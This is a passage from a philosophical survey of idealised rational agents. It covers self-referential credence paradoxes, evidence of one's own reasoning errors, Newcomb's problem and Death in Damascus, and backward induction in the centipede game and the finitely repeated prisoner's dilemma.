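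1. By the principle, the rational credence in "S, and the rational credence in S is 0" is 0.
2. The second half of that claim is equivalent to S, so the whole claim is equivalent to S. The rational credence in S is therefore 0.
3. That is exactly what S states, so we have proved S.
4. The rational credence in something we have proved is above 0, which contradicts step 2.

Schechter considers three responses: giving up the principle, denying that S has a rational credence, and separating credences into levels so that no sentence can be about credences of its own level. He finds a problem with each. Giving up the principle seems to abandon the search for a general rule about how our credences should fit our views of what is rational. Denying that S has a rational credence means that there is no rational credence for some apparently meaningful sentences. Campbell-Moore objects to levels because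 we ordinarily speak of a person's credences without dividing them into levels.

### Refusing to believe that one is an anti-expert

Alice's case differs from L because she has to learn about her boss's rule. An anti-expert about a question is an agent whose beliefs about it are reliably wrong. Campbell-Moore reports that Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational agent should never believe that it is an anti-expert. On this view, Alice should not accept that her boss is applying the rule to her.

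As long as she is coherent and has perfect introspection, her credence in the rule can never exceed 0.5. Suppose her credence in the promotion is 0.7. She is certain that this is at least 0.5, so she knows that the rule holds exactly if she is not promoted, and her credence in the rule is 0.3. If her credence in the promotion is instead 0.4, she knows that the rule holds exactly if she is promoted, so her credence in the rule is also 0.4. The limit of 0.5 applies even if the boss has followed the rule with a thousand employees before her and everyone else in the office is nearly certain that he will follow it again.

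Roy Sorensen had defended a similar refusal in 1987, in response to a case by Earl Conee that Raleigh describes in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. When someone switches the device on and puts it on her head, Conee thinks she should suspend judgement about whether her brain is in that state. But if she notices that she doesn't believe it is, she can infer that it is. Conee allows her not to draw the inference. Sorensen thinks this sets too low a standard of rationality. He recommends that she reject the evidence that the device works on her, just as she would reject evidence that she did not exist. He allows her to become somewhat more confident that it works, as long as she never believes it.

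Refusal is consistent, but it makes Alice treat her own case differently from everyone else's only because she could not coherently accept the alternative. An agent with blurred introspection can avoid this. If Alice is unsure whether her credence is above or below 0.5, she can be certain of the rule and have a credence of 0.5 in the promotion.

In other cases, the agent has no evidence to reject. Raleigh gives the example of the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to the thinker's whole state of mind, including that very belief. Anyone who believes this has a false belief, because she is in that state. If she doesn't believe it, she can work out that she is not in the state she would be in if she did, which seems to be a reason to believe it. She can discover all this by reflection alone. Campbell-Moore makes a similar point about sentences like L. Their connection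 with the agent's credence follows from arithmetic, so an agent who knew all of mathematics could not reject that connection.

### Evidence that one's reasoning is faulty

An agent that doubts itself can also have difficulty believing an ordinary theorem. In Christensen's (2007) *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, a logician proves a complicated theorem and checks the proof several times. A colleague then warns him that his friend Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to errors in reasoning, and most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms. The logician has just had coffee with Jocko, and his palms are sweating.

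The logician should apparently become less confident in the theorem, but coherence requires a credence of 1 because the theorem is a logical truth. He might reply that his proof shows the theorem is true, so he made no mistake in proving it. Christensen rejects this reply because it would allow people to dismiss any evidence of error, however strong. Even if the logician is one of the lucky 1% and his proof is correct, ignoring the warning would be irrational.

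An ideal agent never makes mistakes in reasoning, but Christensen argues that it could not be certain of this. A perfect record does not show that it will reason correctly next time. The agent also could not doubt its reasoning in general while being certain of each theorem it had proved. If it were certain of each one, it could count 10,000 theorems, note that it had been right every time, and conclude that it was reliable. That would be like checking a fuel gauge against the amount of fuel in the tank when the gauge is the only evidence of that amount.

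Jordan Howard Sobel proposed in 1987 that ideal agents are certain of their own coherence, partly because a coherent agent who doubted this at all would accept a losing bet. Christensen answers that the bet loses only because the agent happens to be coherent, and that the agent's coherence is not a logical truth.

On Christensen's view, three ideals conflict for any agent with limited information. Its credences should respect logic, its beliefs about its own reliability should fit the evidence, and its confidence in its conclusions should reflect how reliable it thinks its reasoning is. He still regards coherence as an ideal. Theorists can study it by imagining an agent with no self-doubt, just as they may imagine someone who cares only about money when they discuss bets, without thinking it is rational to be like that. But we can't use this method to work out how the logician should respond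 to the warning, because a coherent agent's credence in a theorem is 1 given any evidence.

Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, replies that an ideal agent is certain of theorems because it is coherent, not because it has reasoned its way to them, so evidence that its reasoning is faulty is irrelevant. It might work through some proofs to test its reasoning, but it would already know whether their conclusions were true. Schwarz also doubts that evidence could ever support the claim that a theorem is false, since any evidence logically entails the theorem.

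Schwarz's reply shows that a coherent ideal agent need not be irrational, but it makes the agent less useful for understanding the logician. The agent no longer reasons, so the question of how much to trust one's reasoning doesn't arise. Hooker called this kind of idealisation degenerate. The disagreement with Christensen is also about evidence. An ideal agent can ignore the warning about the coffee if evidence can support only what is logically compatible with it, but even a perfect thinker should take the warning seriously if evidence includes signs that a thinker may have gone wrong.

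The ideal agent may still be a good guide for people with little reason to doubt themselves. If a logician should have a credence of 0.001 that she has made a mistake and the theorem is false, her credence in the theorem should be 0.999, and it should approach 1 as her reasons for doubt disappear. The ideal agent's certainty is no guide for someone who has probably drunk Jocko's coffee.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

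A similar conflict arises when agents think about their future credences. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection principle, which requires an agent's current credence in a claim to be r on the supposition that its credence will later be r. This is sensible for someone who expects to learn more and to reason well. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, discusses a case from Christensen (1991) that creates a problem for the principle.

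An informant who is usually reliable tells a woman that her drink contains a drug called LSP. The drug will make her 95% confident that she has no credences above 0.9. On the supposition that this happens, Reflection requires her present credence in the claim "I will have no credences above 0.9" to be 0.95. But if it happens, she will have a credence of 0.95, so the claim will be false, and coherence requires her present credence in it, on the same supposition, to be 0.

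William Talbott gave a more ordinary example. Someone who remembers this morning's breakfast perfectly may expect that in a year she will be unsure what she ate. The Reflection principle would require her to be unsure now.

Miller answers that these agents are not ideally rational. He compares them with computer systems that suffer a Byzantine failure, in which a faulty component sends out arbitrary values and the system cannot detect or correct the error. Forgetting, drugs and slips in arithmetic can all have this effect on credences, and Miller argues that they leave an agent open to sure losses whether the bets take place all at once or over time. Agents without such failures can satisfy Reflection. An ideal agent would not forget what it had for breakfast, for instance, because it would store its credence and change it only when it got new evidence. Miller accepts that this strict ideal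 is not a norm for human beings, who should sometimes refuse to bet if they suspect something is wrong with their thinking.

Miller's answer deals with agents who will go wrong, but not with those who only have reason to think that they might. In the LSP case, the informant is mistaken and the drink is harmless. The woman's reasoning may be perfect, and the conflict arises because she gives some credence to the informant's warning. To avoid the conflict, Miller would have to require ideal agents to have no credence that they will fail, whatever the evidence. Christensen thinks no evidence could justify this kind of self-confidence.

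However unlikely she thinks it is that the drug will work, coherence still requires a conditional credence of 0 and Reflection still requires 0.95. But as her suspicion shrinks, her other credences approach those of someone with no suspicion. If her credence that the drug will work is one in a million, taking that possibility into account can change her present credence in any claim by at most one in a million.

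## Ideal agents whose choices are predicted

An agent's beliefs about its own choices can cause the same kind of trouble as its beliefs about its own credences, because the agent may change a choice once it knows what the choice will be. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting a choice and making one. A student volunteers for an experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control his thoughts. They tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. He predicts that he will go for a walk, but he hasn't decided to. If he had decided to, he would also expect to go, but his expectation would be based on his reasons for walking rather than on evidence about the neuroscientists.

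### An agent that knows everything it will do

Some philosophers explain what people ought to do by what ideal versions of them would do. On Michael Smith's theory, a person has most reason to do what they would do, or advise, if they were omniscient and perfectly rational. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that such an agent is impossible. He starts with three premises:

1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that it will do something, it cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
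2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible act.
3. An omniscient agent knows, of every possible act, whether it will do it.

Baker then revises the argument. Someone who has decided to mow the lawn knows that he will mow it, but this knowledge comes from his deliberation and so can't be an obstacle to it. Knowledge with some other basis, such as a brain scan or an oracle, can be an obstacle, but it need not prevent deliberation if it falls short of certainty. A writer may know from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline, yet still consider finishing it, because this time might be different. In the final version, non-deliberative certainty rules out deliberation. This is certainty that rests on something other than the agent's own deliberation. An omniscient agent has it about all its acts, since it knows the laws of nature and the state of its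 own brain.

David Hunt had objected that earlier arguments of this kind confuse what will happen with what must happen. Baker replies that an omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist. Suppose the agent is certain that it will stay at home tomorrow. It cannot give up this certainty at will, and no evidence could count against it. While the agent is certain, it cannot rationally decide to go out, and because it is perfectly rational, it cannot decide irrationally either, so going out is not in its power.

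The last step is open to doubt. A perfectly rational agent that sees one job is better than another cannot choose the worse one either, but we wouldn't say it has no choice of jobs. Baker could answer that deliberation settles the choice of job, whereas the question of whether to go out is closed before deliberation begins. This difference is real, but it matters only if it is irrational to deliberate about a closed question, which is what the argument was meant to show.

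Another reply is that the agent could ignore what it knows about its future acts while it deliberates. Baker points out that it makes sense to ignore irrelevant or misleading information, as teachers ignore their students' taste in music when they mark essays. But if the right choice is by definition the one an ideal agent would make with full information, nothing independent of that choice determines what the agent may ignore. Baker allows that a theorist with a different account of reasons could use this reply.

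Baker's general conclusion is that "some procedures, upon reaching perfection, block others". This does not threaten expected utility theory as a whole, because its ideal agent need not be omniscient. The wine grower, for example, is uncertain about the hail. But the argument does apply to an agent that is certain of every logical truth and knows both its own program and all the input the program will receive, because such an agent could work out what it was going to do.

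Several different consistent agents are close to Baker's impossible one. One doesn't know what it will do. Another knows, but can't deliberate and acts on its desires without reflection. A third knows and deliberates anyway, which makes it double-minded. Suppose the only way to defeat an army of demons is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. The agent that doesn't know what it will do can't advise anyone to drink, because it doesn't know whether its ideal self would fight the demons or join them. The agent that can't deliberate could give useful advice here, but would often give worse advice elsewhere. Baker knows of no way to measure which of the three is closest to perfection. As with the capsules and ellipsoids, the result depends on how one approaches the ideal.

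### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Baker's argument requires certainty, but Isaac Levi objects even to credences about one's own choice. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends two claims about a deliberating agent. The weak claim is that it must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. The strong claim is that it should have no credence that it will take any particular option.

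Levi supports the strong claim with an argument about bets. Suppose the wine grower prefers waiting to picking today, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she waits. She can buy the ticket and wait, so she loses nothing at any price up to $1. If the price she will pay shows her credence, she must be certain that she will wait. By the weak claim, picking is not an option for her. The same would be true of every choice, so an agent's only options would be the rational ones, and decision theory would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this by denying that she should have credences about what she will choose.

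Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that being willing to buy the ticket and wait is different from being willing to buy the ticket. If the grower has any doubt that she will wait, a $1 ticket could lose her a dollar and could not gain her anything. Similarly, a driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Levi replies that someone who controls both the bet and the act cannot consider the bet by itself. He grants that an agent can coherently have credences about its own choice, but says they are useless in deliberation.

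*Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. This seems right, because a ticket that pays out if the grower performs an act gives her a reason to perform it. The price she would pay for the ticket is then a poor measure of her credence that she will perform the act, but that doesn't show that she has no such credence. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) goes further and suggests many uses for credences about one's own acts.

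Even the weak claim is a problem for common knowledge of rationality. If Ben knows that he is rational and that sailing in the evening would be irrational, he is certain that he won't do it, so it isn't an option for him. Rabinowicz suggests that theorists need only assume that each player believes the others are rational, believes that each of them believes the same about the other players, and so on. Anna can then still expect Ben to sail in the morning, and Ben needs no belief about his own rationality. This de-idealisation appears to keep the usual results when each player chooses once, but in games played in turns, a player may need to predict their own later choices.

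### Leaving one's own choice out of one's reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives Levi's claims from a more general rule, the acyclicity principle. Under this principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not to the agent's choosing it, except when the choice is a signal to other people. For example, someone may meet a friend at the airport so that the friend will know she chose to come.

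In one of Gaifman's cases, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. A trustworthy Mr Z. promises him a further $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if it earns the bonus it is rational, so it doesn't earn the bonus. The same is true of taking both boxes to get the bonus. Gaifman concludes that the promise can't give Adam a reason to do anything, so Adam should take the $20.

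In a more realistic case, Eve is deciding whether to lend money to Clive. Lending is worth 13 to her if he repays the loan with interest, 7 if he repays it without interest, and −16 if he doesn't repay it. Refusing is worth 0. Eve gives the three lending outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while Cassandra, a good judge of people, gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Eve averages the two opinions, with a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra's, and gets an expected utility of −0.86 for lending, so she should refuse.

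But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record gets worse and her opinion deserves less weight. At a weight of 0.7, lending has an expected utility of 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she does, Cassandra's record improves, and Eve should have refused. Gaifman says that Eve can't rely on Cassandra to make a choice and also treat that choice as evidence of how reliable Cassandra is. She should disregard the second prediction and refuse.

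Gaifman also argues for the principle directly, because people can try to bring about an outcome but can't sensibly try to have the right reasons for bringing it about. He regards the paradoxes as further evidence for a principle that is plausible anyway. The principle works well for Adam and Eve because they have other reasons to base their choices on. It helps less with the earlier offer involving the agent's own program. The value of one option there depends entirely on what the agent chooses, so an agent that isn't allowed to consider its choice can't value that option.

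### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem about prediction in 1960. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. She doesn't know what it predicted.

In some versions of the problem, the predictor is perfect, which invites a consistency objection. If the predictor can't be wrong and has predicted that the agent will take one box, she can't take both, so she has no free choice. Defenders can reply that perfection is only an idealisation, and test that reply by lowering the predictor's accuracy.

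Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes, and treat dollars as utilities. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

EU(closed box only) = 1,000,000p

EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

The first is greater when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, which means when p exceeds 0.5005.

| Accuracy | Closed box only | Both boxes |
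|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what it would bring about. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so if her credence that it holds the million is q, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 for every value of q, and so however accurate the predictor is.

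The idealisation defence succeeds here. Neither theory's recommendation changes as the predictor's accuracy rises from 0.51 to 1, and the expected utilities approach those of the perfect case. A theorist who doubts that a perfect predictor is possible can therefore assume a good one instead. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford 2010) reports that Newcomb did not insist on perfection and that Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print, required only high accuracy. Gaifman replaces the predictor with a long record of trials in which people who took one box usually found the million.

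The predictor must be accurate for each choice separately. Suppose that 60% of people take only the closed box, and that a predictor always predicts this choice. It is right 60% of the time, but it fills the box for everyone, so taking both is better on either theory. Gaifman makes a related objection to David Lewis, who thought that a slight similarity between two people would make one's choice a good enough guide to the other's. Two identical coins in separate rooms are perfectly similar, but we can't predict how one will land from how the other does. An accuracy of 0.5005 for each choice corresponds to a correlation of 0.001, which would take about four million trials to distinguish reliably from no correlation.

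Levi rejects the problem for a different reason, which also applies to imperfect predictors. He says the person must have credences about what she will choose in order to work out how likely each prediction is given her choice. Rabinowicz answers that she may know the probability of each prediction given her choice without having any credence in the choice itself. But this is possible only if she knows nothing more. Suppose she also knows that 99% of people predicted to take one box do so, and that 1% of the others do. If the predictor is also 99% accurate for each choice, these figures fix her credence in taking one box at 1/2.

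### Whether the two arguments describe one game

Wolpert and Benford argue that the two answers to Newcomb's problem assume different games. Let y be the person's choice and g the prediction. Someone who argues for taking one box assumes that the predictor's accuracy is fixed and that the person controls only how likely she is to make each choice:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Someone who argues for taking both assumes that the prediction is fixed and that the person chooses independently of it:

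P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

Each game has a clear solution, but the two games can't both describe the same situation. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the person tosses a coin to decide. In the first game, the probability that it has predicted one box is 0.9 if she takes one and 0.1 if she takes both. In the second, the probability is the same whatever she does. The two games are compatible only if she is certain to make a particular choice. Wolpert and Benford find the same conflict at any accuracy above one half, and therefore regard the assumption that the predictor is perfect as a distraction.

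Whether a choice can be both free and accurately predicted depends on what "free" means. If a free choice must have no statistical connection with the prediction, even 51% accuracy is inconsistent with freedom. But we usually think of choices as free even when our friends can predict them, such as what we order in a café. In this ordinary sense, freedom is consistent with 99% accuracy.

Wolpert and Benford's argument doesn't settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because causal decision theorists need not assume that the choice and the prediction are independent. They can say that the person's character caused yesterday's prediction and will cause today's choice, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. This is a single consistent game in which the two theories still recommend different choices.

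### Agents that do the opposite

Lowering the accuracy would not help if the predictor had to announce its prediction to a contrary agent, one that always does the opposite of what it hears. If the predictor says "left", the agent goes right, and vice versa. Every announcement is therefore false, so a predictor that is right about this agent even 1% of the time is as impossible as a perfect one.

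Such an agent needs no unusual powers, since a simple machine could play the part with a switch that reverses whatever signal it receives. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't choose at random. The contrary agent supports a version of this claim, but its freedom doesn't cause the difficulty, since a machine with a reversing switch is entirely predictable to anyone who keeps the prediction secret. Wolpert and Benford cite a more general proof that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task.

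To find a consistent case, the theorist has to change something other than the predictor's accuracy. They could make the agent contrary only some of the time. If the agent defies the announcement with probability c and otherwise follows it, the predictor is right with probability 1 − c, so 99% accuracy requires an agent that is contrary at most 1% of the time. As c approaches 1, the accuracy falls towards 0, so these cases don't support assuming an accurate predictor of a fully contrary agent.

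The predictor could instead announce a probability. If the agent hears that its chance of going left is x, and then goes left with probability 1 − x, an announcement of 0.5 is correct. But if it goes left exactly when x is below 0.5, no announcement is correct. These two cases differ in the same way as blurred and unreliable introspection in Alice's case. Even the correct announcement of 0.5 has limited use, because a predictor that then guesses left or right will be wrong half the time.

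In Newcomb's problem, this contradiction doesn't arise because the prediction is secret. But a person who knew enough about the predictor could work out its prediction without an announcement and then do something else. If she always did this, the predictor could not be accurate. Replacing a perfect predictor with a good one is therefore a sufficient defence only if the person can't reproduce the predictor's reasoning, and a logically omniscient agent with the right information could reproduce it.

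### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already arranged to be in one of these cities, based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. Unlike the contrary agent, the man doesn't know the prediction, but his intentions are evidence of it.

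Suppose survival is worth 100, the journey is worth −10, and the prediction is 99% accurate. If the man is certain he will stay, he thinks there is only a 1% chance that Death is in Aleppo. According to causal decision theory, staying is then worth 1 and fleeing is worth 89. If he is certain he will flee, staying is worth 99 and fleeing is worth −9. Whichever act he settles on, the other looks much better. Evidential decision theory avoids this problem, because his chance of survival is 1% given either act, so he should stay.

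Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have developed the idea that deliberation can end in a mixed state, in which the man is unsure what he will do. Let x be his credence that he will flee and p the accuracy of the prediction. His credence that Death is in Aleppo is then

D = px + (1 − p)(1 − x)

Staying is worth 100D and fleeing is worth 100(1 − D) − 10. They are equal when D is 0.45, which gives

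x = (p − 0.55) / (2p − 1)

| Accuracy | Credence in fleeing at which deliberation settles |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.438 |
| 0.99 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 0.45 |

If his credence in fleeing is higher than this, staying looks better, and if it is lower, fleeing looks better, so deliberation can settle there. If the predictor's accuracy is below 0.55, he should just stay. The states are consistent, and as accuracy rises they approach the state for a perfect predictor, which is also consistent. Game theorists use similar mixed states for players who predict each other.

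Anyone who accepts Levi's strong claim or Gaifman's principle has a reason to object to the proposal, since it requires the man to have a credence about his own choice and use it in making that choice. The proposal also doesn't tell him which city to go to. He has to be in one of them tomorrow, and as soon as he becomes confident which it will be, he has a reason to prefer the other.

Causal decision theory also gives his options a misleading value in the mixed state. Staying and fleeing each appear to be worth 45, but if the prediction is 99% accurate, only about one in a hundred people in his position will survive. If he could toss a coin that Death could not predict, he would survive half the time.

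## Common knowledge of rationality in games played in turns

In a game played in turns, players see each other's moves during play, and may see a move they were certain would not happen. Assuming common knowledge of rationality causes trouble in such games because the usual argument from this assumption depends on what players would do after a move that the assumption rules out.

### A game that ends at the first move

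The standard example is the centipede game, from Rosenthal's (1981) *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. Two players take turns, and at each turn the player can stop the game or pass. In the version that Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, gave to chess players, the total doubles with every pass, and whoever stops the game takes four-fifths of it. Suppose Anna and Ben play for these amounts:

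| Move | Who decides | Anna's payment if the game stops here | Ben's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Ben | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Anna | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Ben | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | Anna | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Ben | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction solves the game from the last move to the first:

1. At move 6, Ben gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so he stops.
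2. At move 5, Anna expects this, so passing would leave her with $32. She stops and takes $64.
3. At move 4, Ben expects Anna to stop at move 5, and prefers $32 now to $16 then.
4. At move 3, Anna prefers $16 to $8.
5. At move 2, Ben prefers $8 to $4.
6. At move 1, Anna prefers $4 to $2, so she stops.

They leave with $5 between them, although they could have shared $320.

The argument assumes that both players care only about their own money. Each step before the last move also requires confidence about what the other player will do next. If stopping gives Anna some amount x, passing gives her x/2 if Ben then stops, and at least 4x if he passes. Passing is therefore better whenever her credence that he will pass is above 1/7, and the same is true for Ben. Rosenthal thought that players should treat such games like one-person decision problems, assigning a credence to every later choice and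 working backwards. On this approach, Anna should stop at once only if she is at least six-sevenths confident that Ben would stop at move 2, and common knowledge of rationality is supposed to give her that confidence.

### What Ben should think if Anna passes

Anna stops at move 1 because of what Ben would do at move 2. But Ben gets to move only if Anna passes, and backward induction implies that she won't pass if rationality is common knowledge. If she did pass, Ben would have to conclude that she was irrational, that she doubted his rationality, or that some other part of the assumption was false. He might then think the probability of her passing again was above 1/7, in which case he should pass too. And if Anna could foresee this, she should pass at move 1.

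In *Backward induction in games*, Rabinowicz (2000) names several critics who consider the assumptions behind backward induction implausible, if not incoherent, though they don't all identify the same fault.

In *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction* (1989), Cristina Bicchieri shows that in certain games, the theory of the game becomes inconsistent if the players are rational and have common knowledge of it. In the centipede game, the theory implies that Anna stops at move 1. To work out what to do at move 2, Ben has to combine the theory with the fact that she passed, which contradicts it.

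Philip Reny's contradiction arises only once play has begun. As Levitt and colleagues summarise his argument, the players can all believe at the start that everyone maximises expected utility, believe that everyone believes it, and so on. But they can't maintain this common belief after a pass at move 1. Play after the pass need not follow backward induction, so passing may have been rational.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The usual argument that both will always defect assumes that the players believe they will be rational in later rounds. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden objected that players have no right to assume this, since an unexpected move might destroy their belief in each other's rationality. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to repair the argument with a weaker premise, that the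 players do not believe they will be irrational later. This helps if players may presume rationality until they have evidence against it, but a surprising move may be such evidence.

Binmore's *Rationality and Backward Induction* makes the more modest claim that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after someone had departed from it. This implies that the assumptions leave open what Ben would do at move 2, which Anna needs to know, but not that they are contradictory.

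Bicchieri also proposed a remedy in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), which considers whether players can do the reasoning with less knowledge. In a centipede game with four moves, Ben has to be rational at move 4 but needs to know nothing about Anna. At move 3, Anna needs to know that Ben is rational. At move 2, Ben needs to know that Anna is rational and knows that he is. At move 1, Anna needs to know that Ben is rational and has this knowledge about her. If she passes anyway, Ben can suppose that she did not realise how much he knew. That is consistent with everything he needs to know, so he still expects her to stop at move 3 and therefore stops at move 2.

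But Anna moves again at move 3. What she knows at move 1 implies that Ben will stop at move 2. If he passes instead, some of it was false, and she has to decide how much of it to rely on. Limiting the players' knowledge therefore shifts the contradiction from move 2 to move 3. To remove it, a theorist has to say how players revise their beliefs after an unexpected move.

### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where players see every earlier move, the players will reach the backward-induction outcome.

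*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains the model behind the theorem. Each possible state of the world includes a strategy for each player, which specifies what the player would do at every turn, including turns that never come. Players know their own strategies but may be unable to tell some states apart. The 1995 theorem requires what Aumann calls substantive rationality, which means players would act rationally at every turn they might have, even one they know will never come.

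Much of the criticism concerned this requirement, so Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, did without it. He assumes only material rationality, which means that players act rationally at the turns they actually have. His proof depends only on the order of the payments, so it covers the game in the table:

1. Consider every state in which it is common knowledge at the start that the players are materially rational. Find the latest move that play reaches in any of them, and suppose that it is move 5.
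2. In some state, then, Ben passes at move 4 and Anna stops at move 5.
3. Because of the common knowledge, Ben knows that play will not go beyond move 5. He therefore knows that passing will earn him $16.
4. He could have had $32 by stopping at move 4, so he was irrational at a turn he actually had. This contradicts the assumption.
5. The same argument works for every move except the first, so the game must end at move 1.

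Aumann points out that this proof relies on what happens before a given move, not on what would happen after it. It does not use any claim about what Ben would do if Anna passed.

This answers one form of the consistency objection. The assumptions are consistent, since they are all true if each player's strategy is to stop at every turn and this is common knowledge. They become contradictory only if we add that Anna passes.

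But the theorem does not explain why Anna should be confident that Ben would stop. Material rationality places no direct limit on what he would do at move 2, because he never gets there. Aumann says the theorem still holds if rational players are those who maximise expected utility. In that case, Anna can rationally stop only if her credence that Ben would pass is at most 1/7. Suppose her credence is 1/2, perhaps because she thinks Ben would be hard to predict if her passing surprised him. If she is rational, she passes, and it follows from the theorem that rationality was never common knowledge, even if both players were rational. The theorem excludes players with such beliefs without showing that anything is wrong with the beliefs.

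The result also depends on how rationality and knowledge are defined. Aumann describes a three-move game in which both players pass at first, even though it is common knowledge that each is materially rational, judged by what they knew before the game. His theorem requires judging players by what they know when they move. He also warns that knowledge must mean absolute certainty, not just a credence of 1. In games other than the centipede, common knowledge of material rationality does not always lead to backward induction.

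Levitt and colleagues quote Aumann's 1992 remark that most people would say of this result that "if this is rationality, they want none of it". They also cite his 1995 paper for the point that a rational player may do best to continue if enough other people are altruistic. On this view, players rarely meet the ideal of common knowledge of rationality, and when they don't, rationality may require them to continue.

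### Beliefs after a surprise

Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a debate in which Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker then proved that it does not. Both proofs are correct, but they rely on different accounts of what it means to say that a player would be rational at a turn that never comes.

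A smaller game shows the difference. Anna can end the game with $2 for each player, or pass. If she passes, Ben can end it with $1 each, or pass. If he passes too, Anna chooses between $3 each and nothing. By backward induction, Anna would choose the $3 at the end, so Ben would pass, so Anna should pass at the start.

Now suppose that Ben is certain Anna will stop at once. If she passed, he would take it as a sign that she makes foolish choices, and he would take the $1 for fear of ending up with nothing. Anna knows this, so she takes the $2. Each player would act rationally at every turn, given the beliefs they would have by then, yet the players don't follow backward induction. On Aumann's interpretation, Ben's stopping would be irrational, because he knew before the game that Anna would choose the $3. On Stalnaker's, Ben may give up that belief when she surprises him. Stalnaker (1998),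 in *Belief revision in games*, accordingly holds that the rationality of a choice depends on players' beliefs and on their policies for revising them.

Stalnaker's interpretation seems better for a theory meant to guide the players. Ben will have to choose with the beliefs he has after seeing Anna do something he was certain she would not do. Aumann could answer that she won't do it, but a theorist should not make this true by definition, for instance by refusing to call a game ideal if it contains surprises. Weirich (1998), in *Idealizations*, does not weaken the idealisations of game theory, but warns against stipulations meant to protect a claim about ideal games.

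The belief that the players start with isn't enough by itself. Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, shows that backward induction does not follow even if the players have a true common belief in rationality before the game begins. It follows if they also revise their beliefs in the right way, and theorists have suggested several ways of doing so:

- Ben can treat Anna's pass as a lapse with no bearing on her later moves. Clausing's "forward belief" condition requires confidence of this kind. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, make a related point, that a claim about players' rationality may become true after they have learned that it is false. "Anna will be rational from now on" is false just before her mistake, but may be true just after it.
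- Ben can change his mind about what Anna wants. In Perea's (2004) *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, surprised players go on believing that their opponents are rational, and change their view of the opponents' preferences as little as possible. Ben might decide that Anna would rather see him get $8 than take $4 for herself, but that she is otherwise as selfish as he thought.
- Ben can credit Anna with as much rationality as her moves allow. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) call a belief strong if a player keeps it for as long as it is consistent with the evidence, and use this idea to give sufficient conditions for the backward-induction outcome. Anna's pass shows that she has not followed the whole chain of reasoning, but she may have followed most of it, and in that case she will stop at move 3.

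All these policies are consistent and lead Ben to stop at move 2, so backward induction doesn't require a contradictory agent. But none of the policies is compulsory. If Anna has passed once, it seems at least as sensible to suspect that she is the sort of person who passes. A defender of backward induction has to show that rational players would not draw that conclusion, and can't do so by appealing to common knowledge of rationality, because Anna's pass has already refuted that assumption.

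### A small chance of a different kind of player

A theorist can assume that players are slightly less than certain from the start, rather than ask how fully certain players would respond to a surprise. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues did this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982).

In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a > 1 and the other gets b < 0. The sum of a and b is below 2, so taking turns exploiting each other is worse than cooperating. If both players know how many rounds there are, they should defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they should defect in the second-to-last round too, and so on back to the first.

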